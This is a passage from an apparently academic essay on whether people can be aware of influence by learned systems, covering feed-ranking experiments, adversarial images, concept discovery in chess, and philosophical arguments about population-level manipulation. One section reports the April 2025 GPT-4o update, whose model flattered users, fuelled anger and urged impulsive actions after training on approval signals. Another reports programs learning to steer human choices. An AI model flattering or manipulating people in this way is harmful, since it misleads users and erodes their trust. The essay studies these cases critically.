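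The response gap is also fairly narrow, at least for the squares, because it is easy to understand why people return to a square that has rewarded them. But Dezfouli and colleagues described the tactics without testing how much each one influenced the volunteers, and they left the relation between the tactics and known cognitive biases to future research. The experiments hardly address the adaptation gap, because the programs did not keep learning from the volunteers and nobody played for long. One result was still a small warning, because the program with the squares steered the imitation to the target 76% of the time but real people somewhat less often.

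### A chatbot update that pleased too much

OpenAI had to explain a learned behaviour after millions of people had encountered it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

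OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not report removing the changes one by one to see which mattered.

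OpenAI's checks before the release had looked good, but none of its standard tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the signals from users were positive.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured approval, preferences and use, all of which a sycophantic answer can raise, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest. If developers reward sycophancy during training by relying on such a measure, testing with the same measure will probably not reveal the problem.

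Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew before the release. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to later reporting in The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone did warn that this version was too sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway because it had brought users back more often. If that is right, OpenAI knew more about the behaviour than its account suggests, and either underestimated it or cared more about return visits.

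Part of the model gap closed quickly. Once people had a name for the behaviour, they could look for it in a single conversation, and OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. The adaptation gap was harder to close. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neither statement includes any measurement of how those few days affected anyone's beliefs or relationships.

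### Is it enough to know the objective?

Someone might reply that developers know enough about their systems because they chose the objective. A company that trains a feed to bring people back knows what the feed is for, can observe its inputs and outputs, and decides that it is fit to release. It should not be able to claim ignorance just because it has not traced how the parameters produce the effect. Nobody would excuse a brewery for failing to mention that beer makes people drunk just because its chemists could not explain how alcohol acts on the brain.

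This seems right as a point about responsibility. OpenAI itself accepts that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its job. The objective can also be the most useful thing for a user to know. In the trust game, both versions of the program could open with generous repayments, especially to people who had invested little, so an investor might not have been able to tell from the first few rounds which version they were facing. An investor who knew that the program's objective was to earn as much as possible could have expected the later cuts in repayments without understanding its parameters.

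But the objective was informative in that case because it concerned the same money the investor cared about. The objectives of feeds and chatbots often don't cover the changes that people would most want to know about. Twitter could list the likes and replies that its ranking rewarded, but it still needed a huge experiment to discover that the ranking favoured one side of politics. OpenAI chose to reward a thumbs-up, and the resulting model behaved in ways that OpenAI's own published guidelines discourage.

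The objective does not determine the strategy either. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained their program to steer a simple learning algorithm towards one of the squares, it developed quite different tactics from the version for people, although the target was the same. Those tactics steered the imitation of human players to the target only 58% of the time.

The comparison with the brewery also assumes that a company knows what its product does to people, beyond whether it meets the company's objective. A brewery aims to sell beer, but it also knows about drunkenness because people have watched each other drink for thousands of years. A company that has chosen an objective for its feed and measured only return visits is more like the seller of a new drink who knows that customers keep coming back but has not checked what else the drink does to them.

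## Whether a learned mechanism can be put in terms people grasp

There are two reasons why nobody might be able to explain how the invented feed influences people. There may be an explanation people could follow that nobody has found yet, or the feed may work in a way that no human could grasp, however long they studied it.

Undescribed mechanisms are common. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and a medical student can now learn the explanation in an afternoon. A mechanism that people could understand but haven't yet described is only a practical obstacle to full awareness. It still makes sense to ask how people would react if they knew the mechanism, even if nobody can find out yet. But if a mechanism is beyond human understanding, and full awareness includes knowing the mechanism, then no one could ever be fully aware of the influence.

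A mechanism is ungraspable only if nobody could acquire the concepts needed to explain it, or nobody could keep enough of the explanation in mind to make sense of it. An explanation that takes an expert a month to learn is difficult but still graspable, though it won't help someone scrolling on their phone. Showing that a mechanism is ungraspable is hard, because failing to find an explanation, even after a long search, doesn't prove that there is none. Arguments that such mechanisms exist therefore have to be indirect.

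### Concepts that may not match ours

Researchers would normally explain how a feed influences someone by listing the things involved, such as the user's beliefs, the user's preferences and the posts, and tracing how each affects the others. Carroll and colleagues warn that AI systems may not share our ontology, meaning our view of what things exist. A feed's model may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief as distinct from a preference, or to the boundary between the user and the feed. Its calculations might then look nothing like a plan to change someone's mind, even if they reliably change it. Carroll and colleagues add that translating between the two ontologies could be computationally infeasible or even impossible.

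If translation is infeasible, an explanation people could grasp exists, but finding it would take more computing power than anyone has, so the mechanism would remain undescribed, perhaps forever. Carroll and colleagues raise the stronger possibility that no such explanation exists, but do not argue that this is true of any existing system. They also mention that the basic concepts people use to understand the world have changed after major scientific discoveries, which is a reason for some optimism. For example, nobody had the concept of a gene in 1700, and schools now teach it.

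Chess programs provide some evidence on how far machine concepts diverge from human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which are responsible for its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers therefore don't neatly encode the concepts the researchers looked for, but people might still be able to learn whatever concepts they do encode. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

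### Patterns in images that people do not notice

Researchers can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mistake a bear for a truck by changing the photograph's pixels so slightly that people still see a bear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes such errors to "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict what a picture shows but that tiny changes can disrupt. The paper describes these features as incomprehensible to humans.

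Their evidence came partly from training pictures whose labels would look wrong to a person. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog until a classifier classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on such pictures still classified ordinary photographs well. The faint alterations must therefore have carried real information about cats. When the researchers removed non-robust features from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

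Not every strange response has such an explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some altered pictures contain no useful pattern and only exploit a flaw in one particular network. Similarly, some of a feed model's responses may come from quirks of the model that are unrelated to users.

It is also unclear why people miss the patterns that are real. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* mentions two possibilities: our eyesight may not be sharp enough, or our minds may be unable to grasp a pattern spread over a whole image. An instrument could help with the first problem, as a microscope does with bacteria, so only the second would put these patterns beyond human understanding.

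People can respond to such patterns without noticing them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs altered to mislead neural networks. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed each pixel's colour values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People made more errors than when the researchers added the same alterations upside down. The difference was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points, though such large alterations may have raised the error rate partly by obscuring important details.

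Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, used fainter alterations and no time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, with one altered to make neural networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. The researchers asked either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. People's answers agreed with the networks' about five to seven percentage points more often than chance. Even when no colour value changed by more than two levels, people in this experiment chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A neural network that had played no part in designing the alterations did so 85.3% of the time.

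Some psychologists have doubted that people and networks respond to altered images in the same way. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between the two, and it fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details of the design. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. The later experiments used different kinds of images, and their fainter alterations leave less room for such guesses.

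These experiments resemble the invented feed in that training identified patterns that slightly shift people's judgements. The researchers had no ready description of these patterns, but they could describe them in part. People preferred alterations designed with one type of network to those designed with another, and the preferred alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. The correlation between the strength of these edges and people's choices was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the influence. The rest has not been described, but nothing in the results suggests that people couldn't understand it.

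### What mug shots revealed about judges

Researchers have sometimes named a pattern that nobody had noticed. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied judges' decisions about whom to jail. An algorithm that received only the pixels of each defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Something about the defendants' faces was evidently related to the decisions, but the algorithm's output did not show what it was.

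To find out, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a program that generates realistic faces. They altered faces to raise or lower the algorithm's prediction and asked people what had changed. Over 30% of participants described the difference as "well groomed", according to Bocconi University. A second feature was how heavy the face looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that demographics and existing psychological research did not explain these features, and that neither ordinary people nor experts already knew about them, even tacitly.

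Anyone can now tell a defendant in a sentence that grooming seemed to matter, which no judge could have done before this work, and the defendant can object to it. The engineers behind the invented feed could try something similar by generating pairs of feeds that differ as much as possible in the model's predicted chance that a user will return, and asking people what distinguishes them. A difference too faint to notice in an ordinary feed might become obvious when exaggerated.

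Naming the two features helped with the model gap, but they do not explain everything. The algorithm may also have used patterns in the pixels that nobody has named. Much of the response gap also remains, because it is not clear why judges jail well-groomed defendants less often. Judges may see neat hair as a sign of reliability, or well-groomed defendants may differ in some other way that is apparent in court but not in a photograph.

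### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Grooming was at least a familiar concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players might not have at all. When AlphaZero considers a position, its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights on these numbers, written *v*. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered but rated lower, and solved

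$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The condition requires the weighted sum to be at least as high at every step of the preferred sequence as at the same step of the worse one. This would hold if AlphaZero had chosen the preferred moves because they contained more of the concept. Minimising the total size of the weights keeps most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

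They then discarded more than 98% of the candidates in two stages. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not seem to know a concept, trained it on positions illustrating the concept, and checked whether it improved on new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not seem new enough compared with the positions in human games.

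Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. They attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost.

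This is limited evidence that people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts. The study had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that the final puzzles may have been easier or that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A bigger limitation here is that the researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another program, so their success is weak evidence about whether people could learn the ones they discarded.

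The grandmasters also received no written explanation of any concept. The researchers think the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and admit that the examples of a concept may have no clear common feature. The grandmasters seem to have learned to apply ideas that nobody had put into words. This kind of learning might be enough for a person to object to an influence, since people can recognise and resent passive aggression long before they can define it. However, they would need a good set of examples, and most users of a feed won't study it that closely.

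### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people invent words for the concepts that machines use. They accept that machines divide up the world differently than people do, and they expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people. But people already coin words when they need them, such as "doomscrolling", and a good new word is informative even though it leaves out most of the detail. They concede that an existing language may be able to describe any machine concept, though perhaps at tiresome length. If so, people could still grasp a mechanism that has no short name, though less conveniently.

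A new word could also prevent a familiar one from misleading people. Researchers found a part of a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that a new name would have reminded people that the machine's concept probably differs from ours.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well a language model could explain an invented word. They added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a flattering, single-sentence or wrong one. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the explanation, they substituted it for the word in the prompt and measured whether the model behaved the same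 way.

Across seven concepts, the invented words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples in the training data. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from the first model's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% on average, though the one for answers that overuse the word "like" closed just 32%. The best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

One especially odd synonym the model gave was "lack", for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of the model's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also made a different model's answers much shorter. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. A description can therefore predict a model's behaviour well without conveying anything useful to a person.

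These concepts were easy in one important respect, because the researchers had chosen most of them and could already name them in English. The tests also measured effects on models, not on people. But engineers could use the same idea to test an explanation of the invented feed. Suppose they suspected that it worked by placing a slightly dull post before a funny one. They could write a simple rule that did this to the old ordering and show the result to another million randomly chosen users. If the share of users returning rose by 0.8 percentage points, the rule would have reproduced four-fifths of the learned ordering's effect. A rise of only 0.1 points would mean that the engineers had found a real pattern in the feed, but one that explained little of its influence.

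These studies suggest that a mechanism nobody understands is usually one that nobody has described yet. None of them identifies a mechanism that people could never grasp. But the explanations are partial, and the successes come from faces, chess and simple styles of writing, where researchers could generate clear examples. A feed's influence might depend on thousands of small patterns, each understandable alone but too many for anyone to keep in mind together.

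### Three candidates for full awareness

If explanations are usually partial, it matters how much a person must know to count as fully aware. The most demanding standard would be to know every parameter and every calculation that turned a user's history into an ordering of posts. The invented company already has all of this on its servers. With suitable software, a user could check specific claims, such as whether the feed would have been different if they had skipped a certain video. But nobody could read through the calculations and decide whether they minded being influenced that way. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a similar point about a small worm whose nervous system biologists have mapped completely but don't properly understand.

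The complete computation also ends at the screen, so it does not include what happens in the user's brain. If full awareness required knowing that too, nobody would ever have been fully aware of any influence. Full awareness must therefore allow people to leave out detail, just as diners can understand why a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level without knowing anything about neurons.

A list of named concepts is much closer to what those diners know. If the concepts explain how the influence works, the list is a mechanism-level description, and people can use it to judge the methods used on them. A user who learns that a feed breaks off stories before the end might resent that, but be glad to hear that it puts news from friends first. However, people can judge only what is on the list. If the named concepts account for four-fifths of an effect, a user might approve of all of them and still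 object to whatever produces the rest. The choice of names also affects people's judgement, since a company can make a learned pattern sound harmless by calling it "relevance".

An effect-level description is the least demanding candidate. It tells people what the influence changes, in whom and by how much, but not how it does so. The company can already report that its new ordering raised the share of users who return by one percentage point, and with more research it might add effects on sleep, mood or political opinions. People could then judge whether they wanted these effects, including some they would never have connected with the feed. They could not fully judge the feed's methods, because two feeds might have the same measured effects even if one interested people and the other played on their insecurities. Measuring insecurity might distinguish them, but someone would first have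 to think of doing so.

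## Influence that shows only in population statistics

Users who read an effect-level description of the invented feed would learn that the new ordering raised the share of people who return the next day from 60% to 61%, but not whether it had affected them individually. Suppose Ana gets the new ordering on Monday and opens the app on Tuesday. She might have come back anyway, as 60% of people with the old ordering did. She can't tell whether the new ordering made the difference, because she can't observe what she would have done after seeing the old one.

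Better introspection wouldn't solve this. Ana might correctly remember that she opened the app to see a friend's holiday photos, but she might have been just as curious about them under the old ordering. The engineers can't tell either, because they have no record of what she would have done that Tuesday under the old ordering.

### The average treatment effect

Statisticians write Ana's two possible outcomes as Y(1), what she does with the new ordering, and Y(0), what she does with the old one. Each equals 1 if she returns and 0 if she doesn't. The effect of the new ordering on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if she would return only with the new ordering, −1 if she would return only with the old one, and 0 if she would do the same with either. Since only one of the two outcomes occurs, nobody can calculate this difference for her.

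The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all *N* people:

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\big]$$

Each user's effect is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which can be observed. But the average effect equals the difference between the average outcomes under the two orderings, and an experiment can estimate each average from a separate group. Because the company assigned the orderings at random, the million users with the old ordering should closely resemble the million with the new one. Their 60% return rate is therefore a good estimate of the rate the other group would have had with the old ordering. Subtracting it from that group's actual rate of 61% gives an effect of one percentage point.

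An influence is population-level when researchers can detect its effect by comparing groups but not by examining any one person. The invented feed's influence on return visits is population-level, at least on the evidence of a one-day test.

### What X's feed did to political opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured such effects on opinions, whereas the earlier study of Twitter's ranking had compared only whose tweets people saw. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

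Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The middle columns of the table cover the people who began on the chronological feed, and the last column gives the effect of switching the algorithm off for those who began with it on.

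| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities, such as immigration and crime (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
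| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

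A small sample is unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm off showed no effect, since more than three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the other. Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people saw and whom they followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

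People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even the chronological feeds available to them contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it, which would help explain why their opinions don't change back. Gauthier and colleagues accept that there may be another reason. For instance, people who had chosen the chronological feed might care more about control and react differently to the same posts.

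These findings explain part of the influence mechanism, but not why X's model ranked conservative posts higher. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the feed promotes whatever engages people, and that changes in attitude may be a by-product. It is also unclear what in the activists' posts changed people's minds. The posts might have made good arguments, repeated bad ones, or kept certain topics in view.

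The experiment doesn't show that the influence was hidden from the people it affected. Participants knew which feed they had and that the researchers were studying X's feed, but not what the researchers expected to find. Gauthier and colleagues don't report measuring whether people noticed their opinions changing. But even a participant who noticed a change would have had trouble identifying its cause, because about a fifth of the people who stayed on the chronological feed also considered the Trump investigations unacceptable.

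The two halves of the experiment also show how a true description of an algorithm's effects can mislead. X could have told users that turning off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political opinions, and many would have concluded that the algorithm had never affected their own. A useful description has to say which two conditions it compares and which users it covers.

### How many people changed their minds?

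It is tempting to read the first row of the table as saying that the feed changed the minds of 5 or 6 people in every 100. That is only the smallest number consistent with the figures. Let *a* be the share of people whom the switch moved towards the view that the investigations were unacceptable, and *b* the share whom it moved away from it. The experiment reveals only the difference between them:

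$$a - b = 25.2\% - 19.6\% = 5.6\%$$

If the switch moved nobody away from the view, then *b* is zero and *a* is 5.6%. (The table gives 5.5 because the researchers rounded after subtracting.) At the other extreme, everyone who held the view on the algorithmic feed would have lacked it on the chronological one, and everyone who would have held it on the chronological feed gave it up. Then *a* is 25.2% and *b* is 19.6%. This is hard to believe, but the two percentages don't rule it out. Something in between is quite possible, since activists' posts can persuade some readers and put others off.

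These limits are approximate. With about 600 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. About 15% of participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so the figures describe the effect of being asked to switch, which may be slightly smaller than the effect of switching.

Comparing each person's opinions before and after the summer would not show whom the feed had influenced, because the news might have changed some people's minds and the feed might have kept others from changing theirs.

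The same calculation gives a wide range for the invented feed. Among a million users who saw it, the new ordering may have brought back as few as 10,000 who would otherwise have stayed away, or it may have brought back 400,000 and driven off 390,000. The company would measure a gain of one percentage point in either case.

### Three ways to gain one percentage point

Even if the new ordering drives nobody away, the 10,000 additional returns could come about in very different ways.

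The ordering might change everyone by a tiny amount. Suppose each user has some inclination to open the app, and opens it if this inclination is strong enough. The new ordering strengthens it very slightly in all million users. 990,000 of them behave as before, but the other 10,000 were already so close to opening the app that the small increase is enough.

The ordering might instead change a few people a great deal. It could have no effect on 990,000 users and give the other 10,000 a strong urge to check their phones, perhaps because they are lonely or sleep badly. The company does not know who they are, and its average looks the same either way.

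Or the new ordering might raise every user's chance of returning to the app from 60% to 61%. Whether each person returned would still depend partly on accidents, such as a delayed train or a flat battery. If those accidents are genuinely random, there may be no fact about which 10,000 people came back because of the ordering. Each of the 610,000 who returned could say only that there was about a 1 in 61 chance that they would otherwise have stayed away.

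A one-day experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, but further tests might. The company could check whether the effect is larger among teenagers or people who use the app at night, although it would detect differences only between the groups it thought to compare. It could also let users experiment on themselves. Ana might toss a coin every morning to choose an ordering and record whether she came back the next day. If the new ordering only raises her chance of returning from 60% to 61%, she would need about 75,000 days, or about 200 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test. If she is one of the few users who reliably return with the new ordering but would otherwise stay away, a couple of weeks would probably be enough.

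So individuals could detect some seemingly invisible influences if they had a switch to turn the influence on and off. But Ana's experiment assumes that the effect of one day's ordering wears off by the next. The results from X suggest that this may be false for political opinions, since people keep following accounts they found through a feed.

### Small effects on Facebook

Facebook ran two famous experiments of this kind before X's feed took its present form. People designed the changes in both, so Facebook had a better idea of what it was doing to users than the engineers with the hypothetical feed did.

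On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) compared voting records and found that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw this message than among those who saw none, or one additional voter for every 256 people who saw it. A version without the friends' pictures had no measurable effect. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

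The message was shown openly, and its purpose was obvious. A person who saw it and voted still could not tell whether they were the one in 256 it had influenced, because most voters have several reasons to vote. The people affected by population-level influence can therefore remain unidentified even when everything else about it is open.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends of people who saw it. These indirect votes complicate the definition of the average treatment effect, which assumes that Ana's outcome depends only on what the company shows Ana. If it also depends on what her friends see, her outcome "without the message" can vary with which of them receive it. A comparison with people who didn't see the message will also tend to miss part of the effect, because most of their friends did.

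In the other experiment, which lasted a week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). When it reduced the number of positive posts people saw, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Reducing negative posts had the opposite effects. Those who posted that week wrote about 200 words each on average, so a fall of 0.1 points comes to a fifth of a word per person. Since no one can leave out a fifth of a word, this average describes the group but not what happened to any one person in it.

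The paper concludes that people came to experience the same emotions as their friends "without their awareness". This goes beyond its evidence, because the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone what they had felt or noticed. People may also write fewer cheerful posts out of tact when their friends seem gloomy. The users were probably unaware of the experiment, however, since Facebook treated their acceptance of its general data policy as consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

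### Chatbots' favourite words

Training led early versions of ChatGPT to use the word "delve" far more than human writers did, and people began to use it more as well. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked at the 20 words that a chatbot most overused in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in news writing in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1%, while comparable words became slightly less common.

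Speech is better evidence of influence on people than written text, which a writer may have pasted from a chatbot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classified as unscripted, in data that now run to April 2026. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT did not favour and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

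A podcaster who said "delve" in 2024 may always have used the word. If ChatGPT discouraged nobody from using it during those months, 100 of every 144 science and technology episodes that contained it would have contained it anyway. The host of any one of those episodes could therefore estimate a chance of about 30% that ChatGPT was responsible, but would never find out whether it was.

Unlike Gauthier and colleagues, Yakura and colleagues also tested what people notice. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people reported noticing anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The effect on each person's vocabulary was large,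 so a change doesn't have to be tiny to go unnoticed. But the question was about the chatbot, so someone who had noticed themselves saying "mug" more often might not have mentioned it.

The later decline of "delve" suggests that people can respond to a population-level influence once they hear about it. Its use in podcasts fell from mid-2024, and in the sample covering all topics it reached 35% below the level the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using the word, which could explain a return to normal, but a fall below normal looks more like deliberate avoidance by people who had learned that "delve" made them sound like a chatbot. They needed to know only which word had spread and where it came from. It helped that they could recognise the word before saying it, which nobody can do with a slight tendency to open an app.

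### Measuring the power to steer

If individuals can't detect an influence on themselves, a regulator might measure the company's ability to influence them as a group. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to do this. If the firm has *N* users, their definition of its performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[\,\text{distance}\big(z_i,\, z_i(f)\big)\big]$$

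Here *f* is any action the firm could take, such as introducing a new ordering. The variable *zᵢ* is some fact about user *i* under the present system, and *zᵢ(f)* is the same fact if the firm took action *f*. The formula measures the distance between the two, averages it over chance and over all users, and takes the largest average that any available action could produce (or, strictly, the least upper bound of those averages).

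For the invented feed, the fact might be whether a user returns, with a distance of 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Users the new ordering brings back and users it drives off then both add to the average distance, so opposite effects no longer cancel out. That average could be anywhere from 1%, if the ordering drives nobody off, to 79%, if it brings back 400,000 people in every million and drives off 390,000. The company's experiment therefore shows only that its performative power is at least 1%. Orderings it has not tried might have larger effects.

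Such lower limits can still be informative. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which found that an advert in the top position got 0.0048 more clicks per view than it would have got in the second, an increase of 21% over the usual rate for the second position. If the adverts one person sees do not affect what others click, the search company's power over clicks is at least that large.

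The measure can be used without knowing the mechanism or the company's objective, and whether or not users notice anything. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that regulators could use it to assess what a platform could do, as well as to measure what it has already done. Someone must still choose which facts about users to measure, and a company's power over return visits is weak evidence of its power over users' politics. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm. For example, a bus company has great power over when people leave home in the morning, but few passengers object to this.

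### Can a group be wronged if nobody notices?

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an action can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them. If he is right, we can't ignore population-level influence just because it is imperceptible. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current through each of a thousand victims. No single press makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but together they leave every victim in severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer plainly acts wrongly because of what they do together.

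Someone who uses ten apps may be in a similar position if each app's feed takes a few more minutes of their evening than they would otherwise have given it. They might not notice what any one company had done, but they would notice that they never read books any more. The invented feed is a harder case because one percentage point across a million users need not add up to anything that a single user feels, whereas Parfit's victims feel the total. His argument shows that a small contribution to a noticeable harm can be wrong, but it doesn't establish that there is a wrong when nobody notices any harm.

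People can be wronged without noticing, though, as when someone secretly reads a friend's diary. If the new ordering gives 10,000 users a compulsion they would hate to have, those users are wronged even if nobody can identify them. In that case the group has a complaint simply because some of its members do. The case is less clear if the ordering only slightly changes everyone's chances of developing such a compulsion.

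The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar call this kind of influence "stochastic manipulation", by which they mean interventions that are unlikely to change what any particular person does but that substantially affect the behaviour of a group. They believe that this does not gravely wrong individuals, because manipulating someone is wrong partly because it is disrespectful, and an attempt that will probably fail is less disrespectful than one that is almost certain to work.

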